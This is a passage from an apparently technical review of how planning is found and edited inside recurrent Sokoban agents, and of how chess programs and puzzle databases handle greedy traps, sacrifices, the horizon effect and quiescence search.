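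Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found weights in the DRC that extend a planned route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few squares, so another route can replace it. Longer routes should therefore need more updates. This fits the replication's finding that levels the agent needed more thinking steps to solve tended to have longer optimal solutions.

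How much search a level requires seems to matter less. Taufeeque and colleagues solved the levels with A*, a search algorithm that always continues from the state with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. Their estimate added up each box's distance to its nearest target. A* examines more states on levels where this estimate is misleading. The number of states it examined correlated at most weakly with the number of thinking steps the DRC needed. So the DRC probably doesn't run a search like A* with the same estimate, but it could still search with a better one. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value.

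More thinking time does not always help, either. The solve rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, and the agent solved one level with 0 to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more. A search that keeps its best solution so far should not get worse with more time. The agent never had to wait during training, so long waits may put its memory into states it was not prepared for. In another test, a version of the network adapted to larger boards had to push boxes through long zigzag corridors. It solved these levels up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. Enough extra steps should have solved the larger levels too if the only problem were the time a route takes to spread.

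Building a route gradually can still be lookahead. Each push starts from the square where the previous one would leave the box, so extending the chain of pushes works out later states, whereas carrying the fact that there is a wall on the left to another part of the board only makes a present feature available there. But a chain for one box is not enough to correct the early placements. A box on a target blocks another box only once it has been pushed there, so the second box's route has to account for where the first box will be.

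The extra updates may combine the boxes' routes in this way. They may also apply a learned pattern that takes several updates to recognise, such as leaving a target in a doorway until last. Researchers could compare pairs of levels with equally long routes, where box order matters in only one of the two. If thinking steps only give the agent time to extend its routes, they should help equally in both levels.

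Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, accept that behaviour alone can't settle whether the DRC plans. They gave their own DRC(3,3) five thinking steps (15 ticks) and found that a probe predicted the agent's future moves more accurately as the ticks went on. They also saved a copy of the network every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The more accurately the probe predicted a copy's future moves, the more additional medium levels that copy solved when given thinking steps. This links the plans only loosely to the benefit from extra time, since both could improve with training without one causing the other.

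### Newer agents with adjustable computation

*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, by Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), gives a theoretical reason to expect that limited computation can leave an agent relying on heuristics. They prove that tasks exist where the best policy with a smaller computing budget matches the optimal policy on every training problem but does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer ones. The proof requires the smaller budget to grow more slowly than $t/\log t$, where $t$ is the larger budget. It does not show that Sokoban is one of these tasks. In experiments on other tasks, including one where the agent picks up and carries boxes, networks with the same number of parameters usually did better when they repeated their computation more times, though the benefit often peaked at five repetitions.

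*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) trained Sokoban agents similar to the DRC that run their layers only once per move. An agent with two layers started with less complete plans than one with four, but caught up over the next few moves and performed almost equally well. Agents without memory between moves benefited from many more layers, and at the largest computing budget they were still improving at 16 layers. Agents with memory can apparently spread some of the work over several moves, while agents without it must finish that work before each action. This supports the idea that the DRC uses its first few moves, including pacing, to complete its plan.

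In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) built an agent that decides at every move how long to compute and keeps no memory between moves. It repeats the same block of computation up to 16 times, stopping once its action probabilities settle. On Boxoban levels that it solved, the average number of repetitions rose from about 6 with one push remaining to more than 10 with 19 remaining. In failed episodes, the number of repetitions had no clear relation to the pushes remaining. As with solution length in the DRC experiments, a solution with many pushes remaining need not contain a greedy trap.

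Rusch and colleagues also trained probes to predict, from the agent's activations, the pushes in an optimal solution. Between the first and sixteenth repetition, accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push, from 30% to 45% for the fourth, and only from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth. The smaller gains for distant pushes indicate that the agent had a rough outline of the solution almost at once and used most of the extra computation to work out what to do next, rather than to extend its plan further into the future. Correcting a greedy error also requires improving the next push, but these results cover levels in general, not specifically positions where the greedy push loses.

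## Plans read and edited inside Sokoban agents

Bush and colleagues studied what the DRC computes when it has extra time before its first push. They trained probes to predict the agent's future moves from its memory, then edited the memory to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. Taufeeque and colleagues did the same with their own copy of the network on harder levels. Later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined that copy's weights to work out how it builds a plan.

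### One prediction for each square

Each layer of the DRC keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues asked whether those numbers contain the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. For each, the possible answers are "up", "down", "left", "right" and "never". In the 3×3 level drawn earlier, the solution pushes the box down from (2,2) and then left from (2,3). At the start, the answers for box pushes are therefore "down" at (2,2), "left" at (2,3) and "never" everywhere else. After the first push, the answer at (2,2) changes to "never".

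The probe's training labels come from recordings of what the agent later did, so the probe learns to predict this agent's behaviour, including its mistakes, rather than the best solution.

For each answer $k$, the probe computes a weighted sum $w_k \cdot g$ of the 32 numbers $g$ at a square, then picks the answer with the highest sum. Bush and colleagues trained it on 3,000 episodes from the unfiltered Boxoban levels and tested it on 1,000 episodes from other unfiltered levels. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, they calculated F1 for each of the five answers and averaged the scores.

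As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on a description of the board instead of the network's memory, and it did far worse. Including the eight neighbouring squares helped the control a lot but barely improved the memory probe, so the memory at a square already contains most of what the network stores about that square's future. The probe is also unlikely to be doing the planning itself, because a weighted sum over a single square can't compute a route across the board.

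Taufeeque and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the hard levels, giving them 192 numbers per square from all three layers. F1 was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

### How a plan grows

The predictions form connected routes when drawn as arrows on the board, and most of these routes link a box to a target. Bush and colleagues watched the routes develop from tick to tick. Some grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several could grow during the same tick.

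Some routes also changed when they would have caused problems. In one level, the arrows at the first tick showed a short route that pushed a box down into a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor, keeping the agent from reaching the square it needed to push the box further, as well as another box and target beyond it. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the arrows led two boxes to the same target, although one of the boxes could not reach any other target. After about four ticks, the arrows led the other box elsewhere.

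Routes still formed when Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, although in some of these levels the routes later disappeared. When a new wall blocked a planned route partway through an episode, another route replaced it in all five examples. When the researchers instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three examples and kept the longer route in two. They suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones.

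These levels were designed to make the arrows easy to see, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues edited these plans to test whether the agent uses them. They added the probe's weights for a given answer, $w_k$, to the agent's memory at a square, $g$. The edited memory, $g' = g + w_k$, raises the probe's score for that answer. If the agent follows the plan that the probe reads, its behaviour should change too.

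They drew 25 levels of each of two kinds, then rotated and reflected every level to make eight versions, for 200 levels of each kind. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the shorter option.

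The edits were meant to make the agent take the longer route. At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added one arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had made that move. The agent had to supply the rest of the long route itself, and an edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by that route. As a control, the researchers made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

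| Edited layer | Agent path, probe weights | Agent path, random | Box route, probe weights | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between vectors. Each level offers only two routes, so any disturbance on the short one may be enough to send the agent the other way. The clearest result is for box routes in layer 3, where random edits almost never worked and edits using the probe's weights worked four times out of five.

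These levels show that the plans affect behaviour over many moves. However, greedy play and lookahead don't recommend different actions here, because both routes solve the level and a greedy player that measured distance along each route would also choose the shorter one.

### A greedy trap at the entrance to a corridor

Bush and colleagues also built levels in which the greedy push loses. A corridor's only entrance is a target square with a box beside it, and another box and target are at the far end. The drawing shows a simplified version.

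```
#########
#  ######
#  ######
#@$.  $.#
#  ######
#  ######
#########
```

Pushing right fills a target immediately, but the box then permanently blocks the corridor to the other box. To solve the level, the agent has to push the first box up or down, enter the corridor, push the far box onto its target, come back out, and then push the first box onto the target at the entrance. This takes 19 moves. With a heuristic that counts filled targets, lookahead must cover all 19 moves to rank the correct first move above pushing right, so the decision depth is 19. Each extra square of corridor adds two moves.

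The researchers tested the agent on 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 to 14 squares. It solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without any thinking steps. To solve half of the levels at the longer lengths, it needed one thinking step for the next length, two for 10 squares, and three for 14.

In the examples with the longest corridors, the probe showed the agent's planned path growing backwards from the far box during the thinking steps. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan changed from pushing the first box onto the target to pushing it aside. This suggests why the pattern depends on corridor length. A learned rule against filling a target in a doorway wouldn't explain that, because the doorway looks the same however long the corridor is.

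In a similar set of 200 levels, which Bush and colleagues call Cutoff levels, the agent solved none without thinking steps but most with them. The researchers tried to replace those steps by editing the agent's plan. One edit added an arrow on the entrance square, as if the agent already planned to walk into the corridor. Another added an arrow for pushing the first box aside. Both edits could make the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, depending on the layer. In layer 2, the walking arrow worked very well, while the box arrow did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the walking arrow.

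The result for the walking arrow is more informative because that arrow contains nothing about the box, whereas the box arrow directly specifies the right push. To choose the right push, the network has to combine the path into the corridor with the fact that a box on the entrance would block it. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects such conflicts in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing how the DRC corrects a greedy choice.

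### Edits on the hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues made their edits in states from the hard levels, using a method that adapts to the network's current plan. If $p$ is the probe's weights for a direction and $h$ is the memory at a square, they changed the memory by the smallest amount that raises the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

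They also set the scores for the other answers to zero. Bush and colleagues' edit always adds the same amount, which may be too little when the network strongly favours another direction. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they needed the adaptive method to see effects on the hard levels.

The causal effect in the table is the share of edits after which the agent acted as the edit directed. The last two probes predict which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next.

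| Probe | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next-box probe predicts well, but editing with it has almost no effect, so the network doesn't necessarily use information in the form a probe can read. The agent-direction edits had much weaker effects in ordinary levels than in the Agent-Shortcut levels. In an ordinary level, where the agent walks depends mostly on which box it is about to push, whereas the Agent-Shortcut levels offer a free choice between two paths.

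About half of the box edits failed. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent seemed to follow an edit only when the new push would not cause an obvious deadlock. For example, it would not push a box against a wall if the box later had to leave that wall to reach the target. They therefore added the best-case measure, which tries all three alternative directions and counts a success if any works without causing a deadlock. The average covers 24,000 data points and the best case 8,000, which fits three edits per state.

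The rise from 49.3% to 82.5% is weak evidence for the deadlock explanation, because three attempts are more likely to produce a success than one. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded 49.3% of the time, at least one would succeed in $1 - 0.507^3 \approx 87\%$ of states. For agent directions, the same calculation gives about 20%, almost exactly the best-case figure.

Taufeeque and colleagues offer another explanation. They edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the memory still contained the old plan, and the contradiction may have disrupted the network. Bush and colleagues' results partly support this. When they added arrows along the long route but left the short route in place, their edits worked less often, especially for the agent's path. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues edited a box's direction for four steps, and the agent followed each edit.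 When they stopped, it took a shorter route instead of continuing along the edited one.

If edits fail because the agent rejects deadlocks, they should fail mainly when the new push would cause one. If they fail because of contradictory information, they should also fail on safe pushes, and changing the whole route at once should help. Even if the agent does reject obvious deadlocks, that would be only weak evidence of lookahead.

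### Which levels make a fair test

Taufeeque and colleagues criticise Bush and colleagues for testing their probes on toy levels, most of which, they write, don't require long-term planning. The criticism is mistaken about the probes' accuracy, which Bush and colleagues measured on ordinary Boxoban levels. It is fair for the Agent-Shortcut and Box-Shortcut edits, but not for the Cutoff levels, where the agent fails unless it accounts for what lies at the end of the corridor.

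Both routes in a simple shortcut level lead to a solution, so a deadlock can't explain why the agent ignores an edit. The researchers can also check whether the agent follows the new route to the end. On the hard levels, by contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues measured only whether the agent made the edited move, and many failures are difficult to interpret.

The results on hard levels show that the plans matter in the kind of level where planning is useful. However, a level can be hard because of two or three critical pushes and routine everywhere else, so an average over its states is weak evidence about the critical ones. The 200 hand-built levels are limited because they were made from 25 designs and so contain at most 25 separate ideas. Making the same edits to the plans at the push where a greedy player loses a hard level would combine the strengths of both tests.

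### How the weights build a route

The probes show what the plan is but not how the network computes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for the plan in individual channels. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers viewed across the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by hand.

In 20 channels, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction. Another 10 represent the agent's own steps in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Some cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover 10 to 50 moves ahead. If two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened.

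To test whether the path channels carry the plan, the researchers erased each one's stored value and recomputed it from only the previous image of the board, which removed any plan carried over from earlier steps. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The path channels' larger effect was not only due to their greater number, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

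The researchers also edited these channels directly to change the agent's next action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe in the best case, a difference within the margins of error. The improvement was much larger for the agent's own steps, from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues argue that the probes had also picked up channels that only correlate with the plan.

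The network builds a route in several stages:

1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent produce short pieces of route next to them.
2. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, copy each piece one square further in the same direction. Separate kernels work forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker ones start a turn, so routes tend to go straight until they can't.
3. Walls, targets and boxes add negative values that stop a route from running through them.
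4. If several directions compete at one square, each suppresses the others until only the strongest remains.

To illustrate the suppression with invented numbers, suppose "down" has a value of 0.60 at a square and "right" has 0.50. Each update multiplies a direction's value by 1.5 and subtracts the other direction's previous value, with a minimum of zero. After one update, the values are 0.40 and 0.15. After two, they are 0.45 and 0, so a small initial difference has eliminated "right". The researchers tested the real network on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes appeared at first, and then the slightly stronger one eliminated the other. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes remained. Suppression acts only among the short-term channels, so it can leave plans for later pushes intact.

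In one 20×20 level, a route grew backwards from the target to a fork, where it could continue straight up or turn. The straight branch was stronger and suppressed the turn, but it ran up to a wall, turned, and reached a dead end at another wall. There the value became strongly negative, and the extension kernels carried the negative value back along the branch. As the straight branch weakened, the branch that turned at the fork recovered and joined the route growing from the box.

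When the researchers changed the negative values at that wall to positive ones, the plan went straight through it. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had collapsed just after a neighbouring square turned negative. The edit prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding deadlocks.

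This account also explains why the DRC failed on large zigzag levels, however many thinking steps it had. A route's values fade as it gets longer, so extra steps can't complete it. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25×25, compared with 15×15 before. The researchers also found path channels, extension kernels and suppression in four other separately trained copies of the network, so the method isn't specific to one training run.

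### Whether the DRC searches

Extending a route is a form of lookahead, but search also requires comparing several possible lines and choosing among them.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) saw plans replace one another but found no sign that the DRC held several at once or compared their values. They trained a probe to predict the DRC's estimate of its future reward. Using a layer's memory for the whole board, the probe explained at least 97.7% of the variation in that estimate. Using one square at a time, it explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, and the researchers saw no pattern that matched the values of different plans. They think the probe was probably counting the squares the agent would walk on, which almost determines the remaining reward. Partly because they found no values for separate plans, they concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search.

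Bush and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They say the agent's planning strongly resembles a search that works from boxes and targets at the same time, and they take the revised routes as signs of evaluation. However, an agent can change a route because the route hits an obstacle, without comparing its result with that of another route.

The later paper fills part of this gap. In the level with two equally good routes, the network represented both at once and selected one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues argue that the values in the path channels work somewhat like estimates of how good each move is, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them. They also call the DRC a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that pursues a goal by optimizing internally.

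One of their experiments shows that the network doesn't compare the total lengths of routes, although the training reward penalizes every move. They started the network with two partly drawn routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route was missing two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore favours the route that connects first and most strongly, whatever its length. This usually works well because short routes connect sooner.

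By the definition used here, the DRC searches among routes for a single box, and it evaluates them crudely, by whether a route connects and how strongly. The evidence that it searches among complete solutions is much weaker. A greedy trap often involves two routes that both connect, one of which blocks another box. The Cutoff edits show that the network can detect such a conflict, but no experiment has found it comparing the results of filling the targets in different orders. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. In one level from the 2024 paper, it tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

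## Chess sacrifices and how test positions are collected

A chess player who trusts the material count can reject a winning sacrifice or make a losing capture. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) uses the piece values given earlier, with 5 for a rook and 3 for a bishop. Shannon adds that such rules are only statistically valid and that each probably fails in some positions.

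### A knight sacrifice, move by move

Jenner and colleagues use one puzzle as a running example. White moves a knight to g6 (the letter gives the square's column and the number its row). Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The table shows White's material relative to the start, and what a player who counts only material and finished games would choose at each depth.

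| Depth | Last move examined | White's material | Choice at this depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knight to g6 | 0 | A capture if there is one, otherwise a tie between all moves |
| 2 | Pawn takes knight | −3 | Any move that loses less than a knight |
| 3 | Rook to h4 | −3, but White has won | Knight to g6 |

At depth 1, the knight move looks no better than any other non-capturing move. Shannon puts the typical number of legal moves at about 30, so a player who breaks ties at random would rarely choose it. At depth 2, it looks like a blunder, so looking one move further makes the player less likely to choose it. The decision depth is 3.

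That figure assumes that the player recognises checkmate as soon as it happens. In Shannon's sample formula, the king is a piece worth 200 points. A player who relied only on that value would gain nothing until the king was captured, two moves after the rook reached h4, and so would need to search to depth 5.

### Why forced lines are cheap to calculate

With 30 legal moves at every turn, a full search to depth 3 covers 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines. After the knight move, Black has only one reply, so White can find the mate by examining only about 30 lines. Shannon recommends examining checks, captures and threats of mate first, whether or not they look good, because they limit what the opponent can do. He warns against discarding moves that "merely look bad at first sight", such as putting a piece where the opponent can take it.

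People also calculate selectively. Shannon describes an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a chess master chose a move while thinking aloud. The master examined 16 lines of one to nine moves, covering only 44 positions.

The depth of a line is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to find. A network could find the knight sacrifice by following a single line for three moves, without comparing replies. It might also recognise the pattern. Shannon notes that masters know hundreds or thousands of standard situations, including typical sacrifices of a knight on f7 or a bishop on h7.

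### Captures that lose

The opposite mistake is to take material and overlook the reply. Suppose White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn guards. White is a point ahead at depth 1, but at depth 2 Black recaptures and White's net gain is 1 − 9 = −8 points. The reply can also be checkmate. Shannon mentions a rook that can't leave White's back row because it prevents a mate there. If it leaves to capture a pawn, White gains a point and is mated on the next move.

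Rejecting a bad capture usually takes less work than justifying a sacrifice, because White can rule out the capture by finding one strong reply for Black but must have a good answer to every reply to the sacrifice. Sacrifices that leave Black only one legal move are therefore the easiest to calculate.

### The horizon effect

A search that stops at a fixed depth can make a different kind of mistake, which Berliner (1973) called the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. He traced it to the interaction between the heuristic and the rule for ending the search. If the program can delay an unavoidable loss until after the last move it examines, it rates the position as if it had avoided the loss.

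Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, works through an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis. Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop on a4, and a program searches three moves ahead, then follows any captures. If the bishop retreats to b3, a black pawn advances to c4 and attacks it. White's best reply is to take that pawn and let another pawn recapture, which loses 2 points by exchanging a bishop for a pawn.

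The program then finds that it can advance a pawn to e5. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats to b3, and the three-move search ends. The program counts a loss of only 1 point, so it chooses the pawn advance. But Black can still play a pawn to c4, so White loses the bishop as well. On its next turn, the program may give up a rook for a bishop to delay the same loss again.

Friedel also describes a position in which Black could win easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s gave away four pawns one after another to keep the rook, and drew. Hyatt (2006) writes in *Re*, a post on a computer chess forum, that checks and captures are the most common delaying moves because the opponent has to deal with them first.

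Searching deeper only moves the horizon. In Berliner's example, a search that reached the pawn's move to c4 would show that the first delaying move just postpones the loss, but White might have another that pushes the loss beyond the search depth again. The horizon effect can make lookahead worse than greedy choice, because a program that didn't detect the threat wouldn't give up a pawn to delay it.

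### Quiescence search

The usual remedy is to avoid rating a position in the middle of an exchange. Shannon wrote that a heuristic like his applies only to relatively quiet, or "quiescent", positions. *The historical development of computer chess and its impact on artificial intelligence* credits Alan Turing's 1953 paper with a similar rule of rating only "dead" positions, where no captures are outstanding.

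A quiescence search follows this rule by continuing past the normal depth limit, usually with captures only. Let $C(s)$ be the captures available in state $s$. In place of $h(s)$, the program uses

$$V_{\text{cap}}(s) = \max\Big(h(s),\ \max_{a \in C(s)} V_{\text{cap}}(T(s,a))\Big)$$

on the player's turn, with both maxima replaced by minima on the opponent's. The $h(s)$ term is there because neither side has to capture. The calculation always ends, because the players eventually run out of pieces to take.

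When the queen takes the guarded pawn, $h$ is +1, but Black can recapture and bring it to −8. Black chooses the minimum, so the capture rates −8 even at a nominal depth of 1, and the program rejects it. Quiescence search helps with this capture but hurts with the knight sacrifice. After the knight reaches g6, Black's capture brings the rating to −3, and the program never examines the rook move that gives mate because it isn't a capture. Unless White can win material back with a capture, the sacrifice now looks bad at depth 1 instead of depth 2.

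A capture-only search also misses the threat to the bishop in Berliner's example, because the pawn's move to c4 isn't a capture. Shannon's version would continue while a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, but nothing attacks the bishop on b3 until the pawn moves. Hyatt's programs searched one move deeper whenever a side gave check, which exposes delaying checks and finds some mates sooner.

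Most chess programs use some form of quiescence search, which takes exchanges into account, so an engine's choice at depth 1 isn't purely greedy in the sense used here. Researchers who use a depth-1 engine as the greedy baseline will therefore find fewer losing captures than they would with a plain material count.

### How common traps are

In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) counted positions in which one careless move loses by force. A level-$k$ trap is a position from which the opponent can force a win within $k$ moves, counting both players' moves. The player is at risk if some legal move leads to such a position. The level is always odd because the opponent makes both the first and last moves. A minimax search of depth $k+1$ will find the trap before the player makes the mistake.

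The test positions came from 200 grandmaster games and 200 partly random games, in which each move was random with probability 1/3 and otherwise chosen by GNU Chess's heuristic. Each game was stopped after 15, 31, 47 and 63 moves, and the positions were searched for traps of up to level 5, or level 7 for the earlier positions in the partly random games. After 47 moves, about 12% of the grandmaster positions and as many as 15% of the partly random ones contained a trap. With 200 games, sampling error alone gives the 12% figure a range of roughly 7% to 17%.

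These figures don't show how often a greedy player would fall into a trap, because a position counts if any legal move loses quickly, even one that no reasonable heuristic would favour. But the count includes only forced wins, so it leaves out "soft traps", where a bad move loses an advantage instead of the game. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, a 2012 companion paper, reports that soft traps are pervasive even in grandmaster play.

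### Why sampling misses traps

Ramanujan and colleagues were trying to explain why UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), a search method that had worked well in the board game Go, did poorly in chess. Instead of examining every line to the same depth, UCT samples lines one at a time. In its standard form, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\bar{u}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}},$$

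where $\bar{u}_a$ is the average result of the samples that began with action $a$, $n_a$ is their number, $N$ is the total number of samples from that state, and $c$ controls how often UCT tries neglected actions. With enough samples, the averages approach the true minimax values.

The researchers let UCT examine as many positions as the minimax search needed to find the trap. Scores ranged from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the trap move should have scored close to −1. The table shows one position for each level.

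| Trap | UCT's preferred move | Minimax's preferred move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap below its preferred move every time, so it wouldn't have lost in these four positions. But at levels 5 and 7 the gap was no more than 0.010, which is very small for the difference between a playable move and a forced loss.

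Averaging explains much of this. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, one that wins and 29 that draw. Minimax scores the position at −1, but the average over all replies is −1/30, or about −0.03. In a level-5 trap, the opponent must find three winning moves in a row. If only one of 30 moves works each time, random play finds all three once in 27,000 attempts, versus once in 900 for the two moves of a level-3 trap. UCT does better than random play because it returns to replies that have worked, but a winning reply may score no better than the others until UCT also samples the right moves after it.

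Giving UCT more samples helped less than expected. When the researchers started it inside the trap with ten times the computation minimax had needed, its estimate for the level-3 trap quickly fell to −1. For deeper traps, the estimate usually stayed above −0.15, although some runs found the level-7 win. UCT spent nearly 70% of its time beyond the depth where the level-5 win could be found, and nearly 95% for the level-7 win.

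The result applies to UCT as tested, not to every search that samples lines of play. The full Leela Chess Zero engine also samples lines, but it uses a trained network to choose them, and it is among the strongest chess engines. If the network gives the winning reply a high probability, the search doesn't have to find it by chance.

### Composed problems and test suites

The oldest test positions are problems that people composed to be hard to solve. In a post on Lichess, the problem composer Amatzia Avni writes that a valuable puzzle needs a "surprising, counter-intuitive key move". Composers therefore look for positions where a heuristic and lookahead disagree, but they don't state the heuristic and rely on what experienced players expect.

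Engine developers also assembled fixed test suites, such as the Bratko-Kopec test. A bibliography from the International Computer Games Association (ICGA) lists a 1993 recalibration of that test. Others tested positions informally. In 1983, Friedel used one in which White seems lost but can leave a trapped knight uncaptured, so that the computer gives up pawns to save it. A popular commercial machine, set to one of its lower levels, did this and only drew. Such tests become less useful as programs improve. In Friedel's other position, the one with the rook, an engine running in a web browser now wins with a thousandth of a second per move.

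*Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025) trained a neural network to compose chess positions, rewarding it for those with a single winning move that a strong engine could find and a weak one couldn't. The researchers then generated about four million positions and filtered them. This gives "counter-intuitive" a definite meaning, but one that depends on the weak engine. Jenner and colleagues use a weaker network to filter puzzles from human games in a similar way.

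### The Lichess puzzle database

Those puzzles come from Lichess, whose file of 29 July 2026 contains 6,057,356 puzzles, roughly one for every hundred of the 600 million games searched. Lichess re-analysed interesting positions with Stockfish, searching up to 40 million positions for each, and used more than 100 years of processor time. At every step of a solution, any other move must make the player's position considerably worse, except that a puzzle may have several correct mates in one.

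The example below is puzzle 00sHx from the database, with White to move. Capital letters are White's pieces, and N stands for a knight.

```
8  q . . . . . n r
7  . p p k n Q p p
6  . . . p . . . .
5  . P . . p . . .
4  . . . . P . . .
3  B . P P . b . .
2  B . . . . . P P
1  . . . . . K . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White can win 3 points immediately by taking the bishop on f3, so a greedy player who counts material will prefer a capture. The right move is to move the bishop from a2 to e6, which gives check and captures nothing. Black's king can't take the bishop, because White's queen guards it, and its only legal move is to d8. The queen then gives mate on f8. At depth 2, taking on f3 and moving the bishop to e6 both score 0, since Black can answer the capture by taking the bishop on a3. The decision depth is 3, as in the knight sacrifice, but here White gives up no material.

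### What the selection leaves out

A person who opens a puzzle knows it has a winning move, so they look harder at strange moves than they would during a game. A policy network that receives only the board doesn't get this hint. The difference matters when comparing people with networks, or when a prompt tells a language model that the position is a puzzle.

Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* gives the number of puzzles of each type, from an undated version with about 5.81 million puzzles. The percentages below are shares of that total, and categories can overlap.

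| Type of puzzle | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in one | 788,962 | 13.6% |
| Sacrifice | 426,349 | 7.3% |
| Defensive move | 351,617 | 6.0% |
| Quiet move | 239,294 | 4.1% |
| Saving a losing position | 43,026 | 0.7% |

Sacrifices are common in Lichess puzzles, considering that they give up material, though Lichess provides no comparable figure for ordinary games. They are still a minority, so most puzzles in an unfiltered sample won't involve one. A player who recognises checkmate can solve mates in one at depth 1, so for that player the greedy heuristic and lookahead agree on at least one puzzle in eight.

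The puzzles contain few quiet moves, which Lichess defines as moves that don't capture, give check or threaten an immediate capture, but prepare a hidden threat that the opponent can't stop. Positions where the best move brings only a small improvement are missing entirely, because every puzzle needs one move that is much better than the rest. More than 99% of the puzzles end in checkmate or a large advantage. A network that does well on them may still be poor at comparing several reasonable plans.

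The rule also excludes many traps. If a tempting capture loses but ten other moves are safe, the position can't be a puzzle because it has no single right answer. The database therefore mostly tests whether a player can find a win, and much less often whether they can avoid a mistake.

Traps could still be collected from the same file. *Proposing to expand puzzles possible types of scenario*, a forum post by the Lichess user Hott, reports an informal check of 200 puzzles suggesting that each begins just after the opponent has made a mistake. Lichess stores the mistaken move and the position before it. Researchers could select the mistakes that were captures favoured by a stated heuristic, then test whether a network avoids them.

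### Why a puzzle's rating doesn't measure its depth

Lichess rates each puzzle by treating every attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle, so the puzzle gains points when the player fails and loses them when the player succeeds. Lichess's *New puzzles are here* says that new ratings are volatile and that players earn fewer points when they choose a theme, because the theme is a hint.

The rating measures how often people fail, which depends on much more than depth. Lichess's sample puzzles 00sHx and 00sO1 both have three-move solutions, but the first is rated 1760 and the second 998. In 00sO1, White's bishop moves away with check and uncovers a rook's attack on a black rook, which White then takes. People may find this puzzle easier because the pattern is familiar and White has no capture to distract them. For the same reason, a long forced sequence can have a lower rating than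 a short one with an unusual first move.

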